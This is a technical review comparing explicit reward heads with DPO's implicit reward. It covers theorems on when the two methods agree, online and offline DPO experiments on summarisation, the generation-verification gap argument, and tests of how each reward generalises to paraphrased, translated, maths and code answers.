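Swamy and colleagues first prove that the two methods agree under idealised conditions. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of reward functions that the reward model can represent, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ the set of functions $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ for the available policies $\pi$. The basic theorem assumes that these sets are equal and that every optimisation reaches its optimum. It also leaves out the reference model, so the reinforcement-learning stage maximises the average reward plus the policy's entropy. The entropy term, the average of $-\log\pi$, favours spreading probability over many answers.

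The proof is short. Fitting a reward model and fitting a policy directly both minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, here over the same set of functions. If the best fit is unique, both find the same function,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

In the second stage, reinforcement learning searches for the policy whose probabilities are proportional to $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$. But $e^{\hat r(x,y)}$ equals $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$, which already sums to one, so the result is the policy that direct training had found. The argument doesn't depend on how many pairs there are or how well they cover the possible answers, so poor data would lead both methods to the same poor policy.

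A second theorem covers DPO with its reference model. It further assumes that the policy class contains the best of all possible policies both with and without the reference term. The assumption is needed because DPO's solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{\hat r}$. If the learned reward favours answer B by 4 to 1 and the reference model favours answer A by 4 to 1, the policy must be able to give them equal probability. A restricted class might contain a policy that expresses the reward but not the one that combines it with the reference model.

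So if the methods differ systematically, at least one of these assumptions must be false. Swamy and colleagues treat a shared backbone as a fairly close approximation of equal classes, but it doesn't guarantee them, because the head and the policy use different hidden vectors. Shi and colleagues later showed that the two methods can diverge when the classes differ, so a difference in capacity is still one possible reason for the gaps below.

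### Better policies from the same pairs

Swamy and colleagues used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the same Reddit summarisation data as Huang and colleagues. They compared offline DPO with two-stage training, using DPO in both to keep the optimiser the same. Offline DPO trained on the human preference pairs. For the two-stage method, online DPO, they sampled 25 summaries of each post from the policy once, before training it, then ranked them with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. The reward model started from the same supervised checkpoint as offline DPO and learned from the same human pairs.

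Online DPO won more often when GPT-4o compared the summaries, although both methods took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online training further improved the finished DPO policy with no additional human labels. Online DPO's lead in win rate stayed at roughly 10 to 12 points with less preference data.

Swamy and colleagues also tested several explanations unrelated to the reward's form. Nearly tripling the online training set with new prompts barely changed the win rate, which weakens the explanation that extra samples merely make optimisation easier. Online training also improved the DPO policy on a narrow dataset, in which all the summaries came from the supervised policy and GPT-4o picked the winners. This weakens the explanation that reward models are simply better at exploiting varied data, since narrow data should then have removed the advantage. They acknowledge that neither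 factor is easy to rule out completely.

Lin and colleagues found that a reward head generalises better than DPO's implicit reward. Swamy and colleagues objected that this finding didn't explain why two models trained from the same checkpoint on the same data should generalise differently.

### Global, local and DPO reward models

The global reward model is an ordinary explicit reward model, with one linear layer added to the backbone. The local reward model is a policy whose reward is $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is $\beta$ times the sum of the response's token log-probabilities. The DPO reward model also subtracts the same quantity computed under the reference model.

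| | Global | Local | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | $u\cdot h(x,y)$ | $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ | $\beta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ |
| Ranking before training | arbitrary | that of the supervised checkpoint | all answers tied |
| $\beta$ | none | 1/53 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | $3\times10^{-6}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ | $3\times10^{-7}$ |
| Batch size | 64 | 128 | 128 |

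The local reward has no reference model term, so its reward accuracy equals its policy's ranking accuracy. The loss therefore acts directly on the order of the raw probabilities, and strong errors in a reference model can't make the loss low before the policy ranks the responses correctly.

On held-out pairs, the global model did best, followed by the local model and then the DPO model. Swamy and colleagues ran three seeds of each and show the values only in a graph. They call the held-out pairs in-distribution, but many compare combinations of summary sources that are absent from the training data. Some of the drop may therefore reflect unfamiliar answers.

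It is also unclear how much of the drop is in accuracy. The paper describes the plotted measure as validation accuracy in one place and validation likelihood in another, and according to the appendix, likelihood evaluations use each model's validation loss, including $\beta$. With a $\beta$ as small as 0.05, DPO's loss can stay high even on pairs it ranks correctly, so a worse likelihood needn't mean a lower accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy on this dataset and found DPO behind, which supports the overall drop from global to DPO, though the local model's position between them is less certain.

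Swamy and colleagues tested the rewards on new summaries with best-of-N sampling. They drew $N$ summaries from a policy, kept the one with the highest reward, and had GPT-4o judge it. As $N$ grew, the win rates followed the same order as before, with the global reward first, the local reward second, and DPO's reward third. This held for samples from both the supervised policy and the DPO policy. Two orderings of three models agree by chance one time in six, so the match alone is modest evidence, but it shows that the differences matter when a reward is used to choose among new answers. Even DPO's own reward improved the DPO policy's output when used to select summaries, though the global reward ranked them significantly better.

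### Did only one thing change at a time?

The step from local to DPO adds the reference model, but it also raises $\beta$ from about 0.019 to 0.05. If the reference term causes the drop, one possible reason is that the local reward starts with the supervised checkpoint's ranking of summaries, while DPO's reward starts at zero for every summary. That would help only if the checkpoint's log-probabilities ranked summaries better than chance, and Chen and colleagues found that log-probabilities often fail to do so on other datasets.

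Moving from the global to the local model changes more. The global model's learning rate was ten times that of the other two models, and its batch size was half theirs, so it made about 1,450 updates in its single pass, compared with about 730 for each of the others. Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate because they found that it made DPO perform significantly better.

Huang and colleagues had made the opposite choice, giving DPO the reward head's learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. Both studies used the same data and the same family of models, and DPO did worse than the head in both, so its disadvantage doesn't depend on one badly chosen learning rate. However, neither study describes choosing the rate that gave DPO's reward the highest accuracy.

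Razin and colleagues later checked the same two differences on other data. Reward heads still generalised better than implicit rewards trained without a reference model, so removing the reference model doesn't make an implicit reward as good as a head, though including it can make the implicit reward worse, as it seems to have done with the summaries. To check whether the heads' advantage came from using only the last token, they also trained heads on the hidden vectors of all the intermediate tokens, and the gap remained. They acknowledge that intermediate vectors could still make an implicit reward less accurate on tasks where the last token can reverse an answer's meaning.

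Swamy and colleagues don't report training accuracies, so we can't tell from the three-way comparison whether the local and DPO models fitted the training pairs less well, or fitted them equally well but generalised worse. The paper's explanation could account for either.

### Why a reward might be easier to learn than a policy

For many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. Computer scientists widely believe this holds for a large class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly, though nobody has proved it. Swamy and colleagues call the difference a generation-verification gap. They treat a policy as a generator and a reward model as a verifier.

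They illustrate the idea with a maze. A reward model only has to check that a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall. A policy has to pick the right direction in every cell, so the preference data must determine how the directions rank in each one.

A policy's token probabilities contain this kind of foresight. Suppose the policy maximises reward plus entropy. Its preference for a token then depends on the soft value of the text up to and including that token,

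$$Q(x,y_{\le k}) = \log \sum_{y'\,\text{starting with}\,y_{\le k}} e^{r(x,y')},$$

where the sum covers every complete answer that begins this way. Shi and colleagues' $q^*$ plays the same role when there is a reference model.

Suppose an answer is three digits long and has a reward of 5 if its digits add up to 20, and 0 otherwise. Verifying an answer only requires adding its digits, but to choose the first digit well, the policy has to account for how many choices of the other two bring the sum to 20.

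| First digit | Correct endings, out of 100 | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.61 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.51 |
| 9 | 8 | 7.15 |

The ideal policy starts with 9 about thirteen times as often as with 1, and it needs different probabilities for the second digit depending on the first. A local or DPO reward model has to learn its reward through these token probabilities, while a global one can learn the sum directly.

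This doesn't yet explain a gap if both models can represent the same functions, because standard theory then gives no reason for one to need more data. Swamy and colleagues therefore add a second assumption, that large neural networks trained by gradient descent tend to find simple functions and need fewer examples to learn them. A global reward model would then learn a relatively simple reward, and reinforcement learning would produce a policy optimal for it. Two-stage training would in effect search only the policies optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches all policies.

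A further theorem shows that if direct training could restrict itself to those policies, and if the policy and reward classes can express each other's solutions, it would reach the same policy as two-stage training. But nobody knows how to impose the restriction directly. In the abstract of the conference version, which appeared the following year, Swamy and colleagues (2026) argue that the smaller search requires less data.

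The explanation is weakest in its use of the word "simple", because Swamy and colleagues do not measure the complexity of the trained reward models and policies. They suggest using interpretability methods to do this in future work. Their evidence comes from testing the explanation's predictions on particular tasks.

### Experiments that shrink the difference

If the quality of a summary is easy to judge, a small reward model should be good enough. Swamy and colleagues found that reward models much smaller than the policy gave nearly the same best-of-N results as models of the policy's size, and that larger ones gave no visible benefit. This fits the claim that the reward is simple, but it fits less well with Huang and colleagues' results, in which the accuracy of explicit reward models on the same dataset rose from 62.8% to 68.9% between 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. Best-of-N may not be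 sensitive enough to detect a difference of that size.

The next experiment made generation easier by asking for two-word summaries. With answers this short, choosing the first token requires little planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the summaries in the preference data. Online DPO, which had clearly improved on offline DPO for ordinary summaries, now raised the win rate by at most about one percentage point.

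Swamy and colleagues then used a more complicated reward, ranking summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. To compute this score, a reward model would need to know the human summary for every post, and a policy that knew it could copy it. Judging summaries should then be about as hard as writing them. Online DPO didn't improve the score, but a second pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

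Both results match the prediction, but each has another plausible explanation. Two-word summaries also give an implicit reward fewer tokens to sum, which would reduce any disadvantage from summing, whether or not generation is hard. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model had no access to the human summaries for new posts, so it may have ranked the policy's samples too poorly to be useful, which alone would make online training fail.

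Both experiments also measured the final policies, not the accuracy of the rewards. If the explanation accounts for the drop from global to local, the drop should shrink on two-word summaries and on ROUGE-L. Training the three reward models on these datasets would test this.

The experiment with smaller datasets provides less support. The explanation implies that the advantage of two-stage training disappears with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the policy completely. But the win-rate gap stayed about constant as the dataset size changed. Swamy and colleagues conclude that summarisation would need far more pairs than exist, which may be true but makes the prediction hard to test. Shi and colleagues found that a reward head's lead over DPO's implicit reward depended on the number of pairs, but they measured the rewards, not the final policies.

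### An implicit reward can verify without generating

Razin and colleagues address a more specific version of the argument. DPO raises an answer's reward by raising its probability relative to the reference model. This might suggest that the model has to learn to produce correct answers before its implicit reward can identify them, and so the reward is inaccurate wherever correct answers are hard to produce.

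Their Theorem 1 shows that this doesn't follow. Take a task in which every answer is either correct or incorrect, and let $\mathcal{C}(x)$ be the set of correct answers to prompt $x$. They call a reward a verifier with margin $\delta$ if every correct answer scores at least $\delta$ higher than every incorrect one. An implicit reward can meet this standard even though its policy's chance of producing a correct answer satisfies

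$$\pi(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\;\le\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C}(x)\mid x)\cdot e^{\delta/\beta}.$$

The proof constructs such a policy by multiplying the reference model's probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leaving the incorrect answers unchanged, and dividing everything by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward is then $\delta-\beta\log Z(x)$ for every correct answer and $-\beta\log Z(x)$ for every incorrect one, so the margin is exactly $\delta$. Before the division, some probabilities rise and none fall, so $Z(x)$ is at least 1 and no correct answer's probability grows by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

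For example, suppose the reference model answers correctly once in a million attempts, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$. The factor is $e^5 \approx 148$, so the new policy is correct about once in 6,700 attempts, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. A corollary shows that if the reference model's chance of success shrinks faster than any polynomial in the length of the prompt, the chance of success of a policy with a perfect implicit reward can shrink that fast too.

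The theorem is less reassuring when $\beta$ is small or the margin large. The definition of a verifier also implies a lower limit. Relative to the reference model, every correct answer must gain at least a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$ over every incorrect one, so the odds of a correct answer must rise by at least that factor too:

$$\frac{\pi(\mathcal{C})}{1-\pi(\mathcal{C})}\;\ge\; e^{\delta/\beta}\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C})}{1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{C})}.$$

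With $\delta = 1$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the factor is about $10^{43}$. A policy that started with a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly would then almost always do so. A model needs hardly any ability to generate correct answers to verify them with a small margin, but it can need a great deal to have a large margin over every incorrect answer.

The theorem also concerns distributions in general, but a transformer has to produce its distribution one token at a time, which brings back the counting problem from the three-digit example. The problem is again more serious when the margin is larger. The soft values of first digits 9 and 1 differ by 2.55 when correct answers have reward 5, but by only 0.05 when they have reward 0.5. With the smaller reward, a policy could almost ignore the first digit and make its adjustments at the end. Small margins would be enough for reward accuracy,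 but the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as margins grow, and the theorem doesn't show how easily training finds a policy of this kind.

### Checking Hamiltonian cycles

Razin and colleagues therefore tried it on Hamiltonian cycles, which are hard to generate. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, because one only has to confirm that each step follows an existing connection, but no known method finds such routes quickly in every large network.

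They generated 1,000 training and 200 test examples. Each prompt listed the connections of a network with ten points. They included one cycle so that a solution always existed, then added each remaining connection with 20% probability. Both answers visited all ten points, but only the preferred one followed existing connections throughout. They trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from Pythia-1B, updating all the weights for 15 passes at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, with $\beta = 0.01$ for the implicit model.

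| | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Test accuracy | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Correct cycles that the policy generated | not applicable | 0 |

These are averages over three seeds. The implicit reward's lead of 1.3 points amounts to two or three test pairs, so the two models did about equally well. Results were similar with other network sizes, learning rates and values of $\beta$.

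To test generation, Razin and colleagues sampled one answer for each training and test prompt, or 3,600 answers over the three seeds. None was correct, which rules out a competent generator but doesn't show that training left the policy's ability unchanged. Of the 3.6 million possible orders of ten points, 20 trace any given cycle, because a route can start at any point and run in either direction. In a network with a single cycle, a random order is therefore correct about once in 181,000 attempts. A policy that was correct a hundred times as often would still be expected to produce only about two correct answers in 3,600. The count also doesn't distinguish wrong routes from outputs that aren't routes.

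The result refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate correct answers before it can rank them. But ranking these pairs is easier than being a verifier in the sense of Theorem 1. The model only had to score a real cycle above another order of the same ten points. DPO can achieve this by moving probability from the rejected order to unrelated text, which probably explains how the policy ranked the pairs so well at $\beta = 0.01$ without producing a single cycle. Using a reward to select the best of many new answers is harder, because the policy may produce errors unlike those in the training pairs.

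The task also suits a reward that adds up token scores. A wrong route contains at least one step between unconnected points, and the policy can lower the probability of the token where this happens. The quality of a summary may be harder to divide among tokens, because a summary can consist of accurate phrases and still leave out the main point of the post.

### Reward accuracy and the quality of the final policy

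Razin and colleagues limit their conclusion to reward accuracy. They accept that generation-verification gaps may explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but deny that such gaps explain why explicit rewards rank unseen pairs better. They attribute the difference in ranking mainly to implicit rewards relying more on the particular words in an answer.

Their evidence counts against the claim that verification requires generation. It is weaker against Swamy and colleagues' version, in which a policy can learn to rank answers but needs more data. The cycle experiment is relevant here because 1,000 pairs were enough for the implicit reward to match the head on a task where generation is hard. But both models scored close to 100%, so a difference in how much data they need would be hard to see. Training them on 50, 100 and 200 pairs would be a better test.

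The case for the explanation is stronger for final policies. Two-stage training improved the summaries under several controls, and its advantage nearly vanished on the two tasks where Swamy and colleagues had predicted this. Even so, a reward head that ranks fresh summaries better for any reason would also choose better pairs for online DPO. If implicit rewards depend too much on wording, that could produce the same improvement on ordinary summaries even if judging them were as hard as writing them.

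## Paraphrased and translated answers: why the implicit reward generalises differently

Razin and colleagues explained the difference between the two rewards by working out how one step of gradient descent on a preference pair changes the reward of another answer. With a reward head, the change depends on how similar the answers' hidden vectors are. With DPO's implicit reward, it also depends on whether the answers contain the same tokens, so what the model learns from one wording may not carry over to another with the same meaning. In their tests, the reward head did better on paraphrased and translated answers, while DPO's implicit reward often did better on maths and code.

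### How one training step changes the reward of another answer

The analysis keeps the hidden vectors fixed, so training changes only the head's weights $u$ in the explicit model and the unembedding matrix $U$ in the policy. Take a training pair with margin $m$ and gradient weight $g = \sigma(-m)$. A step with learning rate $\eta$ adds $\eta g\,[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)]$ to the head's weights. The explicit reward of any other answer $y'$ to any prompt $x'$ therefore changes by

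$$\Delta r_{\text{explicit}}(x',y') = \eta g\; h(x',y')\cdot\big[h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big].$$

The update raises an answer's reward if the answer's hidden vector is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. The answer's tokens affect the reward only through that vector. Pretrained models tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so the update can improve the reward assigned to a paraphrase that shares no words with the training answers.

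The implicit reward is easiest to follow one token at a time. The log-probability of token $a$ after a context $c$ is

$$\log\pi(a\mid c) = U_a\cdot h(c) - \log\sum_v e^{U_v\cdot h(c)},$$

where $U_a$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose a training step raises the log-probability of token $b$ in another context $c'$. The resulting change in $\log\pi(a\mid c)$ is proportional to $\rho\; h(c)\cdot h(c')$, with

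$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] \;-\; \pi(a\mid c') \;-\; \pi(b\mid c) \;+\; \sum_v \pi(v\mid c)\,\pi(v\mid c').$$

The similarity of the hidden vectors is now multiplied by a coefficient that depends on the tokens. The term $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The two negative terms are the probabilities of each token in the other's context. The sum at the end is large when the model gives high probability to the same tokens in both contexts.

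If the tokens are the same, $\rho$ can't be negative, and a step that makes the token more likely in one context also makes it more likely in similar contexts. If they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, especially when each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms often do. For example, making "yes" more probable after "The answer is" takes probability away from "sure".

For whole answers, the effects add up over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Writing $\rho^{w}_{kj}$ and $\rho^{l}_{kj}$ for the coefficients with the preferred and the rejected answer, the change is

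$$\Delta r_{\text{implicit}}(x',y') \approx \eta\beta^2 g\sum_k h(x',y'_{<k})\cdot\Big[\sum_j \rho^{w}_{kj}\,h(x,y_{w,<j}) - \sum_j \rho^{l}_{kj}\,h(x,y_{l,<j})\Big].$$

In an example with invented numbers, a prompt asks for a one-word answer, and the policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "sure" 0.3, "no" 0.2 and "never" 0.1. Both models take one training step on a pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". The table leaves out the constant factors in front of each formula.

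| Answer | In the training pair? | Hidden vector after the answer | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | preferred | (1, 0.2) | +2.02 | +0.8 |
| no | rejected | (−1, 0.1) | −1.99 | −1.2 |
| sure | no | (0.9, −0.1) | +1.79 | −0.2 |
| never | no | (−0.8, 0.3) | −1.57 | −0.2 |

For "sure", the coefficient is $-0.3-0.4+0.3=-0.4$ with "yes" and $-0.3-0.2+0.3=-0.2$ with "no", and the difference is −0.2. The head now ranks "sure" above "never", although it was trained on neither. The implicit reward has lowered both by the same amount, so the negative coefficient doesn't harm its ranking of the two words, but the step doesn't improve that ranking either.

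### Why two unseen tokens stay tied

Theorem 2 in the paper generalises this example. It assumes that the hidden vectors are fixed, that every training answer is a single token, and that some setting of each model's trainable weights ranks all the training pairs correctly. Training either model is then logistic regression. With a small enough learning rate, gradient descent brings both losses towards zero and both training accuracies to 100%.

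Now test the policy on two tokens, $a$ and $b$, that never occur as training answers. Both follow the same prompt, so the normalising sums cancel, and after $t$ steps the implicit reward margin is

$$\beta\big[U_a(t)-U_a(0)\big]\cdot h(x) \;-\; \beta\big[U_b(t)-U_b(0)\big]\cdot h(x).$$

The loss depends only on the rows of tokens that appear in training pairs. The rows for $a$ and $b$ get no gradient, so both brackets are zero at every step. All such pairs remain ties, which gives a reward accuracy of 50% however well the hidden vectors represent meaning. The policy's raw probabilities for the two tokens also stay in the same order as in the reference model.

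The reward head can do better than DPO's implicit reward because it uses $h(x,y)$, the hidden vector after the answer token. As training continues, the head's weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator $u^*$, the shortest weight vector that gives every training pair a margin of at least 1. The head eventually ranks correctly every test pair that $u^*$ ranks correctly. If the hidden vectors separate good from bad answers in the same way for unseen tokens, the head's test accuracy can reach 100%. Otherwise, the theorem doesn't guarantee any level of accuracy.

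The implicit reward's weakness is in generalising to new answers rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues point out that Shawn Im and Yixuan Li had proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts when the answers are the same as in training.

The exact tie depends on freezing the backbone. If training also moves $h(x)$, the policy can use what the pretrained unembedding matrix already encodes about the two unseen words. Moving $h(x)$ in the direction $U_{\text{yes}}-U_{\text{no}}$ changes the log-ratio of "sure" to "never" in proportion to

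$$(U_{\text{sure}}-U_{\text{never}})\cdot(U_{\text{yes}}-U_{\text{no}}),$$

which is positive if words with similar meanings have similar rows. A fully trained policy therefore has a way to generalise that the theorem excludes. Longer answers also share many tokens with the training data, unlike the test answers in the theorem. Razin and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications. They reply that training the backbone adds further terms to the update without removing the token-dependent ones, and that their experiments, which trained all the weights, still agreed with the theory.

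### Agreement and disagreement in new words

The simplest of these experiments used the Persona dataset, whose prompts ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. Razin and colleagues sampled 80 training and 40 test prompts. They wrote four preferred answers that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected answers that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both types of reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three seeds and 50 passes through the data. Then they replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "My response would be certainly" for agreement and "I lean toward nope" for disagreement.

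| Answers | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | test | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | test | 100% | 1.9% |

Other learning rates and values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results. The head's success fits the theory well. The maximum-margin separator that Razin and colleagues computed from the untrained models' hidden vectors ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

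The implicit reward's 2% is odder, because the theorem predicts a tie rather than a reversal. The opening words of the answers may explain it. Two of the four rejected training answers begin with "My" and none of the preferred ones do, so DPO will make "My" much less likely as an opening. Both agreeing paraphrases also begin with "My", while the disagreeing ones begin with "I", which opens no training answer. The penalty on "My" could be enough to reverse the ranking.

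If that's right, the result is good evidence that the implicit reward depends on particular tokens. The head could have used the same opening words as a shortcut and still ranked every paraphrase correctly. However, we could then conclude little about paraphrases in general from the 2% figure, because there are only two paraphrases of each kind and swapping their openings might raise the implicit reward's accuracy a great deal.

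### Six models trained on UltraFeedback

A larger experiment used ordinary chat answers and six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both rewards on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, making five passes with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and $\beta = 0.01$. They tested both rewards on 200 held-out pairs and on three versions of those pairs altered by GPT-4.1: one paraphrased with as little overlap in wording as possible, one translated into French and one translated into Spanish. In a manual check, 39 of 40 paraphrases kept the original meaning. They also used maths and code pairs to test a larger change of subject, which the paper calls a domain shift.

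They also checked how well both rewards fit the training pairs, which Huang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues had left uncertain. Both rewards ranked more than 99.3% of the pairs correctly, with a loss below 0.04, so limited capacity or failed optimisation on these pairs can't explain the differences below.

The last column shows the share of the 18 model-seed combinations in which each reward was more accurate. Differences within one percentage point count as ties.

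| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit | Explicit ahead / tie / implicit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held-out | 75.2% | 64.6% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 100 / 0 / 0% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 72 / 17 / 11% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 89 / 11 / 0% |
| *Average under token-level shift* | 66.5% | 60.2% | |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 22 / 0 / 78% |
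| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 39 / 22 / 39% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 0 / 28 / 72% |
| *Average under domain shift* | 62.1% | 72.0% | |

The gap on held-out pairs is 10.6 points, far more than the 2.7 points Lin and colleagues found with Gemma-2B on the same dataset. Razin and colleagues also attribute the 10.6-point gap to wording, since held-out answers have similar content to the training answers but use different words. The amount of data is probably part of the reason. Lin and colleagues counted 340,000 pairs in their version of UltraFeedback, and Shi and colleagues found that the head's lead grew as the dataset shrank.

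The near-perfect fit also required DPO to move the policy far from the reference model. A mean loss below 0.04 implies a mean margin above 3.2, which at $\beta = 0.01$ is a change of at least 320 nats per pair on average. A policy that has memorised its pairs to this degree may rely more on their wording than one trained for a single pass over a large dataset.

### Less accurate, but not always less robust

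Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust than reward heads to token-level shifts. The implicit reward was less accurate on average on all three altered test sets, but it was also less accurate on the original answers. The drop in each reward's accuracy is a better measure of robustness than its accuracy on the altered sets.

| Change to the held-out answers | Explicit reward loses | Implicit reward loses |
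|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 6.5 points | 6.7 points |
| French | 10.7 points | 3.0 points |
| Spanish | 9.0 points | 3.4 points |

Both rewards lost about the same number of percentage points of accuracy on paraphrases, but the implicit reward started closer to the 50% expected from guessing. It therefore lost almost half of its margin over guessing, while the reward head lost about a quarter, which supports the theory.

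The translation results don't support this explanation. A French answer should share fewer tokens with the English training answers than a paraphrase does, so the head's lead should have grown, but it shrank to 2.9 points. One possible reason is that translations keep names, numbers, formatting and relative length, which the implicit reward could use. Another is that these small models' hidden vectors may represent French less well than English, which would hurt the head's performance.

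The French result is also the least certain. The paper's standard deviations cover only differences between seeds, and all the models were tested on the same 200 pairs. An accuracy of 65% on 200 pairs has a sampling error of about 3 points, which more seeds would not reduce.

### The implicit reward's lead on maths and code

After training on UltraFeedback, DPO's implicit reward was 22 points more accurate than the head on RewardBench maths and 8 points more accurate on code. The theory implies only that the head should have no particular advantage when the subject changes. It doesn't explain why the implicit reward did better, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work. The implicit reward was also more accurate on these two sets than on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so the maths and code pairs may contain some cue that a log-ratio captures easily.

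They then trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of maths answers. Here RewardBench maths counts as a token-level shift, because its subject matches the training data, and the chat sets count as a domain shift.

| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH, held-out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench maths (token-level shift) | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| UltraFeedback, average of four versions | 48.1% | 46.1% |
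| RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| *Average under domain shift* | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The two rewards were equally accurate on training and held-out pairs, but on RewardBench maths one was nearly perfect and the other did about as well as chance. This comparison is less controlled than the one with paraphrases, because the two maths datasets contain different problems and may differ in more than wording.

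In the earlier table, the implicit reward ranked 73.7% of the same RewardBench maths pairs correctly after training on chat, compared with 51.5% here after training on maths. Both runs started from the same network, so the chat result shows that it can rank most of these pairs correctly, and a lack of capacity can't account for the lower figure. Instead, DPO seems to have learned something about the RewardMATH answers that doesn't hold in RewardBench.

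The averages under domain shift, 50.5% and 51.7%, are close, but they combine two different results. Both rewards were slightly worse than guessing on chat answers, while the implicit reward led by 13.6 points on code. It did so after both kinds of training, which suggests that the cause lies in the code pairs rather than in a particular training set.

### Testing other differences between the two rewards

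The gap remained in two controls run by Razin and colleagues. One trained a reward head on the average of an answer's hidden vectors, and the other trained an implicit reward without a reference model. Both controls started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used UltraFeedback, with three seeds. Both kinds of head did better than the implicit rewards on altered wording, while both kinds of implicit reward did as well as the heads or better on maths and code. The controls are imperfect because the averaged head uses the vector after each token, whereas a policy predicts a token from the vector before it. Removing the reference model also removed $\beta$, which in effect raised it from 0.01 to 1. But with the same Llama model, the pattern also held at higher and lower learning rates and values of $\beta$, so an unlucky choice of either is not a good explanation for the gap.

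A third type of reward model, the explicit generative reward model, gives stronger evidence for the role of tokens. After the answer, it adds a question asking whether the answer is correct, and it uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. Like a policy, it uses the unembedding matrix and token probabilities. But it always scores the same word, so the answer's own tokens can affect the reward only through the hidden vector.

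| Training data | Test pairs | Head | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | held-out | 75.2% | 71.4% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | token-level shift | 66.5% | 66.6% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | domain shift | 62.1% | 61.6% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | held-out | 97.1% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | token-level shift | 98.8% | 91.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | domain shift | 50.5% | 56.3% | 51.7% |

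In most rows, the generative model's results are much closer to the head's than to the implicit reward's. The implicit reward's problem therefore seems to come from scoring an answer by the probabilities of its own tokens, and probably not from using token probabilities in general. However, the generative model was also trained with a different loss, which raises the probability of "Yes" after preferred answers and "No" after rejected ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the parameterisation.

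### Follow-up work in 2026

In the closest follow-up, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) studied why iterative DPO usually produces better policies than a single run on fixed data. They trained a reward head and a DPO policy from the same fine-tuned Pythia checkpoint, with 1.4 or 2.8 billion parameters, using the same optimiser, learning rate and batch size. The prompts and answers came from HH-RLHF, but they relabelled the pairs with a separate reward model based on Mistral-7B, so the true preferences were known and disagreement between human raters could not affect the comparison.

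The explicit model classified pairs of newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, which agrees with the response-shift test by Lin and colleagues. Both were trained with the same learning rate, and it is unclear whether that rate suited DPO, a question that Huang and colleagues' comparison had also raised. The judge was itself a reward model, and its preferences may be easier to reproduce with a reward head than with a policy.

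Zhang and colleagues also report that the explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the true ones. That result needs more caution than the accuracy result, because their formula for the implicit probability leaves out $\beta$, which affects the probabilities but not the accuracy. If DPO trains with $\beta = 0.1$ and the log-ratios of two answers differ by 10 nats, the preference probability in the training loss is 73%, but the formula without $\beta$ gives more than 99.99%.

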